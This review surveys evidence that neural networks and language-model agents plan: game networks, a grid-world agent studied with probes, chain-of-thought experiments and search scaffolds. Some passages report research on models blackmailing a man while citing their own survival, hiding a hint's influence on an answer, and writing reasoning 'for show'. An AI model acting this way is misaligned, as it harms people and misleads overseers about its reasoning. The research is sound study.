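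Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the search explored move $a$ from the current position. The search explores a move more often when the positions that follow look good, so the target contains the results of looking ahead. The network has to match this target in one pass, so it benefits from doing some of the look-ahead itself. In the forgotten puzzles, this kind of search would have put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the training method did not teach the network to make these mistakes.

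Language models first learn to continue human text. Some of that text records the results of careful planning, as a strong player's moves do, but much of it can be predicted with only a good sense of what usually comes next. The text also describes many different worlds, often only in part. A network trained on championship Othello games may be a better comparison than one trained on random games, because people rarely write down the strange situations that would expose a gap in the model's knowledge. Later reinforcement learning on tasks brings language models closer to the Sokoban network, because it rewards results.

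The architectures also differ. Leela receives the complete position as input and spends its whole forward pass on one move. The Sokoban network can repeat its loop before it acts, whereas a language model has to write more tokens to get more sequential steps. Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. The game studies do show that a network can learn to plan without being programmed to. They also set a standard of evidence, which is to find the predicted consequences inside the network and show that changing them changes the network's choice.

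## An agent in a grid world

The game-playing networks that showed the clearest planning had each learned one game from scratch. Arghal and colleagues looked for similar abilities in a general language model acting as an agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that writes a chain of thought before it answers, navigate mazes drawn in text. They studied how it behaved, what map of the maze its activations contained, and how many of its future moves they could read out.

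### The task

The grids are squares of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side. Symbols mark the walls, the open cells, the agent and the goal, and each cell takes exactly one token. Wall density has six levels, from 0 (an empty room) to 1 (a maze with no circular paths). The prompt contains the whole grid and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasons, then answers with one move (up, down, left or right). A program carries out the move and shows the model the new grid.

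The researchers generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each. They compared its moves with those of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A move counts as correct if it lies on any shortest path to the goal.

### What a simple habit would explain

Accuracy fell from 97% of moves on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 67% in the densest mazes. It also fell with distance from the goal, though in the smaller grids distance had little effect once the researchers accounted for size and density.

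A planner with limited abilities would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that habitually stepped towards the goal. In an empty room, every such step lies on a shortest path, so a perfect score there requires no look-ahead. In a maze with no circular paths, only one move from each cell is correct, and it may lead away from the goal. Most cells in a corridor have two exits, so a random choice between them would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 67% is therefore not very impressive.

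The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or to how often the agent reached the goal, so the agent is unlikely to depend on memorised layouts or on a preference for one direction. The result doesn't rule out a habit of stepping towards the goal, because that habit works just as well in a rotated grid.

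### The useless key

In a harder version of the task, a locked door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key first. The agent did this in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were correct. However, the prompt instructed the model to go to the key first and then to the door, so the agent had to find the routes but didn't have to work out the order. A planner could work out the order by predicting that the door would stay shut without the key.

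The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The 75% figure is less striking than it seems, because only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, and in open space roughly half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given cell.

A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a habit than the detours are, because taking the key doesn't make the route longer. The agent reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

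A cached policy explains the detours better than calculation does, since collecting a key when there is no door adds steps and brings no benefit. Keys in games are nearly always worth collecting, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association in training and doesn't fully suppress it. The prompt may have contributed, because the one they print for all the key experiments explains at length how keys open doors. Still, the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs, so the habit only sometimes determined its move. Leela's bias towards safe moves competed with its look-ahead in a similar way.

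### Decoding the map

To find out what information about the grid the agent encoded, the researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. They trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classify the cell as wall, open, agent or goal. A fifth label marked positions outside the smaller grids. Applying the probe to every cell produced a map of the grid.

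A probe with a hidden layer labelled about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe never exceeded 39%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. However, the design of the linear probe explains its failure without any such assumption. For each label $c$, it computes

$$\text{score}_c(x, y) = u_c \cdot h + v_c\, x + w_c\, y + b_c$$

and chooses the label with the highest score. Here $h$ is the list of activations, $x$ and $y$ are the cell's coordinates, and the other symbols are numbers learned in training. Within one grid $h$ is the same for every cell, so it raises or lowers a label's score equally everywhere. As a result, each label can cover only a single region without dents or holes. A grid has walls along all four sides, and the only such region that includes them all is the whole grid. The linear probe would have failed even if the activations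 had contained a perfect map in linear form. The probes that read Othello boards avoided this problem by learning separate weights for each square.

Later evidence supports this explanation. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 5×5 grids, using separate linear weights for each cell. It recovered 96% of cells, and the entire map in 72% of cases. Its grids were smaller and its prompts listed known cells by coordinates, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model can clearly store a map in linear form.

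The 70% figure also includes some easy cells. In a 7×7 grid, 24 of the 49 cells belong to the outer wall, which a probe can label correctly without any information about that particular maze. The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. When Arghal and colleagues took the single cell the probe rated most likely to be the goal, it was the true goal in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Even in the largest grids, the predicted positions were on average less than two steps from the true ones. The map is imprecise, though, because the probe labelled about a dozen cells as the goal on 15×15 grids.

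### Moves that fit the decoded map

The researchers ran A\* on the decoded maps to find out how many of the agent's mistaken moves were optimal on its own map.

| Wall density | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
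| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves fit the decoded map, and 58% of its mistakes would have been optimal if that map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

One problem with this argument is that the agent's moves fit the true grid slightly better (87%) than they fit the decoded map. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which has to pick one cell for the agent and one for the goal even when the activations leave several possible. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but a move is also more likely to count as optimal when there are more candidates.

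Second, the probe's errors can make a habit look like a reasonable choice. Suppose the goal is to the right, behind a wall, and the agent moves right into a dead end because it always moves towards the goal. The probe misses between a sixth and a third of wall cells. If it misses this wall, the decoded map shows a clear path and the move counts as optimal, even if the model represented the wall correctly. A better test would compare the decoded maps with maps that have the same number of random errors.

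### Reading out future moves

The researchers then trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from activations recorded at the start of a run. The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. From the activations before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time.

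The activations therefore contain some information about moves several steps ahead. But random guessing is too easy a baseline, because real routes are predictable. If the goal is far to the right in an open room, "right, right, right" is a good guess for anyone who knows roughly where the agent and the goal are. The decoded map shows that the activations contain these positions, so the decoder could have predicted a likely route from them even if the activations contained no plan. The agent also saw a new grid and reasoned again before each later move, so it didn't need to choose those moves at the start.

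After the model reasoned, decoding its moves from its activations became more accurate for sequences of up to four moves but less accurate for longer ones. The map also became harder to decode. In one comparison, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal cells it found fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a broad picture of the grid and narrows it down to the next move. This is plausible, since by the end of its reasoning the model usually gives one move a probability close to 1. It no longer needs the map at that token, and it can still attend to the grid in the prompt.

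Another probe estimated the number of steps left to the goal, which matters for planning because it gives the value of a position in these grids. The best estimate was off by 2.7 steps on average. A step towards the goal leaves the agent only two steps closer than a step away from it would, so the estimate is too coarse to show that the agent compares moves by where they lead.

### Attempts to change the move

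Arghal and colleagues ran a causal test using pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the agent moved correctly in both grids and no single move was correct for both. Patching a single layer, at the grid tokens or at the tokens the probes had read, never changed the move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers always changed it. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the patching itself did not visibly disrupt the agent's choice.

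It remains unproven that the agent uses what the probes found, because copying all layers, though it succeeded, doesn't isolate a map or a plan. Copying every layer at the grid tokens amounts to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer can carry over a decision the model has already made.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had more success with a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave it a list of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads that carry the next subtask. They then copied these heads' output from just before the model wrote a subtask in one programming language into a run where it was writing in another. The model carried out the copied subtask in the new language in up to 96% of cases, counting partial solutions. The heads therefore carry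 what the code should do rather than a fixed string of tokens. But the prompt listed the subtasks, so the model didn't have to choose any of them by predicting results.

### Better moves that the agent doesn't make

Luo and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models represent the value of each possible move. Their agent sees only the four cells next to it, but the prompt keeps a list of everything it has seen so far. The value of a move is minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal after it, assuming that unseen cells are open:

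$$V(s, a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

Here $s_a$ is the cell that move $a$ leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them.

A linear probe decoded the values of all four moves from activations recorded before GPT-OSS-20B began to reason. It identified the best move in nearly every state, including states where a known obstacle forced a detour. Yet in 37.5% of states, the probe identified the best move and the agent chose a worse one. The probe was right in almost all the states where the agent made a mistake, so false beliefs are a poor explanation of failures on these small grids. They may still explain some failures on the larger grids that Arghal and colleagues used, where the agent's internal map is less precise.

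Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little consistent effect on the choice. Luo and colleagues got better results by learning how activations change when the prompt marks a cell as blocked instead of free, then applying similar changes in later layers. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 58% to 64% on 100 test grids. But the learned changes may include more than value, because blocking a cell also changes the map and the likely next move.

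The agent clearly meets only the first of the four conditions, since it represents the goal's position before it moves. The values that a probe can read suggest that it also predicts, at least roughly, where each move would leave it, which would satisfy the second. The agent could use these values to compare moves, but none of these experiments traced the comparison itself. The evidence is weakest for the fourth condition, because the agent so often acts against these values.

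Some of that gap may arise while the model writes its reasoning, after the point at which Luo and colleagues read its activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning text strongly affected an agent's actions. Steering the activations at the last few reasoning tokens produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction.

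### When the agent can't see the whole grid

Full information makes the task much easier, because the agent can plan each move afresh without remembering earlier ones. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding every cell until the agent came within three cells of it with a clear line of sight, so the agent had to remember where it had been and decide where to look. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort didn't help. The model's chain of thought dealt almost entirely with the next step from its current position and rarely mentioned its past moves.

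GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked and returned to known dead ends, though the researchers didn't see it try to walk into walls. They suspect that training on maths and code doesn't carry over to mazes. They describe these trials only informally, and stronger models have come out since. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) found that none of the language models it tested beat a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger, but left open whether stronger models would.

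## Planning in written reasoning

The grid-world agent wrote a chain of thought before every move, but most of the experiments on it examined activations. Written reasoning lets a model take many more sequential steps than a single forward pass does. Current models often propose an approach in writing, work out where it leads, drop it and try another. They must have learned to do this in training, since nobody programs these steps. The steps may not determine what the model does next, because a model can also write out reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

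### Learning to search in text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to search by showing it written examples of searches. They used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers ran simple search programs on 500,000 problems and wrote out each attempt as text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier positions. Only about 57% of these attempts reached the target. They trained a second model on only the best solution to each problem. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on best solutions.

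The search programs used a built-in routine to compute which numbers would remain after each operation. The model had to predict these numbers itself, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as an internal world model. This fits the definition used here, although the world consists only of arithmetic. The training text left out the scores the programs used to rank their options, so if the model also ranked options, it did so in its activations.

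The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed that a model can develop such behaviour without example searches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to a model trained on ordinary text. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. It did not judge the reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and each response $i$ got a score relative to the others:

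$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The score applies to the whole response, so a useful check and a pointless aside in the same correct response get the same credit.

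R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these changes of direction. These phrases don't always introduce a new idea. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model stops partway through to declare an "aha moment", then repeats its first step, squaring both sides of the equation.

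A trace of this kind can contain every part of a plan. The example below is invented rather than taken from a model. An agent has to run some tests on a computer whose disk is full.

| Constructed trace | Role in the plan |
|---|---|
| The tests need 2 GB of free space, so I have to free that first. | Desired outcome, set as a subgoal |
| I could delete the whole logs folder. | Candidate |
| That would free 5 GB, but the server writes to that folder and would crash. | Predicted result |
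| So I won't do that. | Rejection |
| I could delete only the logs that are more than a month old. That would free 3 GB and leave the folder in place. | Second candidate and its predicted result |
| 3 GB is enough, so I'll delete the old logs. | Check against the subgoal, and choice |

As written, this trace meets the first three conditions for planning. But warnings about deleting folders are common in text about servers, so a model could choose the safer command first and then produce the whole trace by imitating such text. If the choice depends on the prediction, replacing "would crash" with "would be unaffected" in the trace should make the model more likely to delete the whole folder.

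### Where checking and backtracking come from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites earlier research that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning began.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much these early habits matter. They trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the game Countdown. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Before the training began, Qwen's text showed four behaviours more often than Llama's: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

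They then trained Llama on example traces that contained these behaviours before repeating the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Traces that ended in wrong solutions worked just as well. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so the benefit came from what the text contained, not just the extra computation. This is good evidence that the behaviours cause the later improvement, at least for 3-billion-parameter models on one game.

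Qwen also stopped writing out its evaluations as training progressed. Early on, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it listed attempts until one worked, so a reader could see that it had rejected the earlier attempts but not why.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked what reasoning training adds to a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types and, for each type, found a steering vector that makes the base model write such sentences. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model processed it in parallel. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply.

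The measure of success was how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On one set of competition problems, a 32B base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid closed about 60% of the gap between the other two. Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. They steered only about 5–12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, they closed an average of 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitating a stronger model's traces teaches it new ones.

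The controls support part of this. Choosing the type of sentence at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. But deciding when to backtrack requires detecting that the current approach is failing, and in the hybrid the reasoning model did this. A base model that can write "let me try something else" but can't determine when to write it still lacks an important part of a search procedure.

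### Byrnes's thin layer of consequentialism

Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning of this kind adds only a thin layer of consequentialism to a system that still gets most of its competence from imitation. One of his arguments is that it provides much less information than training on human text. Text training gives the network the correct next token at every position, while a long attempt at a maths problem may yield only a right-or-wrong result. He also cites a finding that when a model trained by reinforcement learning gets an answer right on its first try, the version without that training usually gets it right at least once in a thousand tries. Picking out one attempt in a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1024$, and he estimates that ordinary text training supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. He grants that a modern model's chain of thought shows some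 consequentialism, because the model writes tokens that lead to a solution more often than chance would.

The two studies of base models mostly support Byrnes's view. Reinforcement learning worked much better on a model that already backtracked, and steering a small share of tokens gave most of the same benefit. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters and were tested on number games and maths. The results are weak evidence about frontier models that have had much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Byrnes says he doesn't know what the leading companies do internally.

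A small amount of information can also change behaviour a lot. Suppose a task has ten stages that must all succeed, and training raises the chance of success at each stage from 15.6% to 77.9%, the two AIME scores. The chance of finishing the whole task then rises from less than one in 100 million to about 8%. In the chess network Leela, steering one late layer was enough to make it play most of the winning moves it had found and then dropped. A small part of a system may determine whether it acts on predictions it can already make.

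Imitation and consequentialism may also not be alternatives. The Stream of Search model first learned only by imitating searches that programs had run, which taught it to predict results and abandon options that failed. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, it solved some problems that none of those programs could. Conversely, reinforcement learning can produce a cached policy, because it strengthens whatever came before a reward. How a model learned a procedure therefore doesn't settle whether it uses that procedure to choose by predicted outcomes.

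### Replacing sentences in the chain of thought

The most direct way to find out whether written reasoning matters is to change it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a model's trace just before a given sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the answers from runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning to those from runs that kept the original sentence:

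$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ when the sentence stays, and $p'(a)$ is the share when the model replaces it. If 80% of runs give the right answer with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement, and all other runs give the same wrong answer, the importance is about 0.38. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is zero. All runs start from the same text, so apart from chance, any difference must come from the sentence and what follows from it.

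Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, changed the answer more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Calculations also affect the answer, but the plan usually determines which calculation the model does. Once it has written "convert the number to decimal first", for example, it will usually do the same calculation each time it is rerun from that point. The main results come from only 20 traces by one 14B model, though the researchers also applied their methods to other reasoning models.

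A model may also restate an idea after researchers remove it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They tested four open reasoning models in a scenario where an AI system can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an even choice between two options. Sentences that formed the plan to blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

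In these traces, the plan influenced the action much more than the stated motive did. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are mostly rationalisation. They are probably right about the sentences, but a goal that the model picked up from the scenario could remain in its activations even when the trace no longer mentions it.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers change the text. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail completely. Experiments that edit traces by hand may therefore underestimate how much models rely on their reasoning, and they can also mislead researchers about which part matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model may seem to depend on its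 last reasoning steps when it is only copying the answer stated there. The study tests this by removing the sentence "The answer is" followed by the number, or by changing only the stated answer and leaving the correct steps in place.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Some reasoning leads up to an answer that was already likely. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a 14B model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers picked traces in which the model chose the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They copied the beginnings of these traces into prompts without the hint, and the more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. With the hint, the model also wrote "wait" 30% less often.

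The text in these traces affects the answer but misrepresents where the answer came from. *What's the plan?* treats such cases as latent planning, in which the plan is in the activations and the chain of thought carries it out. On this reading, the model represents the suggested answer in advance and writes reasoning that leads up to it, much as Haiku wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

An agent's decision to act can also form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a music player's volume control. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then steered the models' activations towards or away from a tool call. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering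 reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while steering with an unrelated vector reversed none.

When a user asked one of the models, which had only a volume control, to play "Baby Shark", it normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote reasoning that concluded it should set the volume to 100. This shows that a model can write a justification for an action that researchers have steered it towards. Because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote both its reasoning and its answer, the result doesn't show that the decision is normally fixed in advance. The probe may also have detected features of the request that make a tool call likely, such as whether a suitable tool is available.

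*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and tests whether that decision forms before the written reasoning. A probe on the activations before reasoning scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the text. The decision became easy to read from the activations only near the end of the chain of thought. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the same position in the prompt. The same kind of decision can therefore form before the model writes anything or during its reasoning, depending on whether it reasons before answering.

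### Tasks that need the written steps

Task difficulty helps explain when written reasoning matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall and a harder set of graduate-level science questions. They tracked each model's answer by reading it from the activations with a probe, using an instruction to force an early answer, and having a second language model try to infer it from the text written so far.

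On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the text reader could identify the answer, so much of that reasoning was for show. On the graduate-level questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the model wrote. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show.

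Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident. This cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe showed a large change of answer, which suggests they usually reflect real uncertainty. Their timing matched the change less consistently, so a particular "wait" may not mark the moment the answer changed.

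A model also has a fixed number of layers, so if a problem has more dependent steps than those layers can handle, the model must pass some intermediate results through written tokens. For example, the star-graph models solved 20-step paths once they wrote out the route. The tokens don't have to express the results in words that a reader would understand.

Both models in *Reasoning Theater* date from 2025, and newer ones can do more in a single pass. The study also found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family could settle on an answer earlier in the text. Later models may not need written reasoning for tasks that require it today, so the tasks on which a written plan is real rather than a performance will probably change.

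### Explicit steps and a learned procedure

Written reasoning can meet more of the four conditions than any case discussed so far involving a general language model. The text can include the outcome, predictions of what several options would lead to, and the rejection of some of them. On hard problems, the model's answer depends on what it writes, and sentences that state a plan have some of the largest effects on that answer. It is less certain that the model compares options, because models often try them one after another and stop at the first that works, and they may weigh options without writing anything down.

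The evidence is weakest on whether a particular prediction affects the agent's choice. These experiments replaced plans, motives and hints, but none reversed an agent's written prediction and checked whether the agent switched to the action that the new prediction favoured. Doing so with the disk-space trace would test whether its prediction influenced the choice. Without that test, the evidence that agents plan in text is stronger than the evidence that they choose actions by their predicted consequences.

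The planning that does occur is learned. R1-Zero's developers supplied a template that told the model to reason before answering, a reward for correct answers and the usual loop that feeds each token back into the network. None of these specifies how to propose an option, predict its result or decide when to give up on it, so the network itself determines which step to write next. Even the Stream of Search model, which was trained on the output of search programs, ran its own searches after training.

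## Programs that search with a language model

Some scaffolds run a search and call a language model for proposals, predictions or scores. These systems choose by predicted outcomes because people programmed them to. They can still show how well the model predicts an action's outcome and how much those predictions improve the choice.

### Reasoning via Planning

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built one of the clearest examples, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They argued that language models lacked an internal world model. To supply one, they gave the same model two prompts, one to propose actions and another to describe the situation that an action would produce.

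RAP combines these answers using *Monte Carlo tree search*, a standard planning algorithm. The program builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. It goes through four stages many times:

1. *Selection*: starting from the present state, the program follows the most promising actions until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion*: it adds several possible next actions, and the model predicts the state that each would lead to.
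3. *Simulation*: it continues from one of these states, taking the action with the best immediate score each time, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. The model predicts every new state.
4. *Back-propagation*: it passes the rewards from the finished path back up the tree and updates the value of each action on that path.

In the selection stage, the program chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right]$$

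Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried that action there. The second term is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried, and $w$ sets its size.

Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C within two moves. The program considers two first moves and scores each finished path by the share of the two conditions it meets. On the first run, it puts A on B. This meets one condition, but B is now covered and can't move, so the path scores 0.5. On the second run, it puts B on C, then A on B, and the path scores 1.

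With $w = 1$, the formula now gives $0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33$ for starting with A and $1 + 0.83 = 1.83$ for starting with B. The program therefore starts with B on each run through the fifth. It has then tried B four times and A once, and the totals are 1.63 for B and 1.77 for A. The sixth run therefore starts with A, in case the earlier run missed a better path there. After the last run, the program returns the path with the highest reward, which starts with B.

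The result depends on the predicted states. If the model's prediction left out that A is on top of B after the first move, the program would treat B as free to move. It could then put B on C with A still on top, and this plan would also score 1 even though it breaks the rules.

### What RAP gained

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem much like this example. The program lists the legal actions, the model predicts what each would change, and the program updates its description of the blocks. The reward for each action combines the log probability that the model gives the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets.

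| System | 2 actions needed | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten attempts | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 runs | 100% | 88% | 42% |

LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, was much weaker than GPT-4. Ten separate attempts improved its results very little, so extra attempts alone don't explain RAP's gain. On the longest problems, though, RAP only matched GPT-4.

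The two parts of the reward correspond to habit and prediction. The probability of an action measures how likely the model is to write it next, which is how a cached policy would rank it. The count of goal conditions depends on the state the model predicts the action would lead to. In a separate comparison, RAP solved 46% of problems using only the probability, 21% using only the goal conditions and 88% using both. The predicted outcomes therefore affected the choice, but RAP also relied heavily on habit.

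RAP helped less in school-level maths, where an action is a sub-question and the next state contains its answer. It solved 48.6% of problems with ten runs, compared with 46.8% for taking the most common answer from ten chains of thought.

### Tree of Thoughts and WebDreamer

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) uses a simpler search. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose "13 − 9 = 4", which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then uses a second prompt to have the model rate whether those numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program continues from the best-rated options, and a complete solution takes three steps.

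*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 4% of Game of 24 puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tree of Thoughts did significantly better on all three of its test tasks but was expensive to run. In the Game of 24, it visited about 70 nodes per game and called the model four times at each, for a total of roughly 280 calls.

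*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a program that predicts the results of actions before taking them, because an order placed on a shopping site can't be freely undone like a step in a number game. At each step, a model suggests several clicks or entries and removes irrelevant ones. A model then describes how each remaining action would change the page, and GPT-4o rates the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action, carries out the action with the highest average, and repeats the process from the real page that results.

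In one example, a WebDreamer agent looking for a disk can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. It predicts what would follow each action and clicks "Electronics", which scores 0.8.

| System | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search on the actual pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
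| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |

VisualWebArena runs on copies of websites that researchers can reset, so a search program can visit pages and go back. The other two benchmarks use live sites. On VisualWebArena, tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer but took about four times as long. The test sets were small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live was about five more tasks out of 104.

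### Which part does the planning

The program and the model divide the four conditions between them in slightly different ways.

| Condition | RAP in Blocksworld | Tree of Thoughts | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome represented in advance | Program stores the goal conditions | Prompts state the target, 24 | Prompts state the user's task |
| Consequences predicted | Model predicts changes to the blocks | Model works out the remaining numbers and rates them | Model describes the changed page |
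| Alternatives compared | Program compares rewards | Program compares the model's ratings | Program compares average ratings |
| Choice depends on these | Program returns the best path | Program drops poorly rated options | Program executes the top-rated action |

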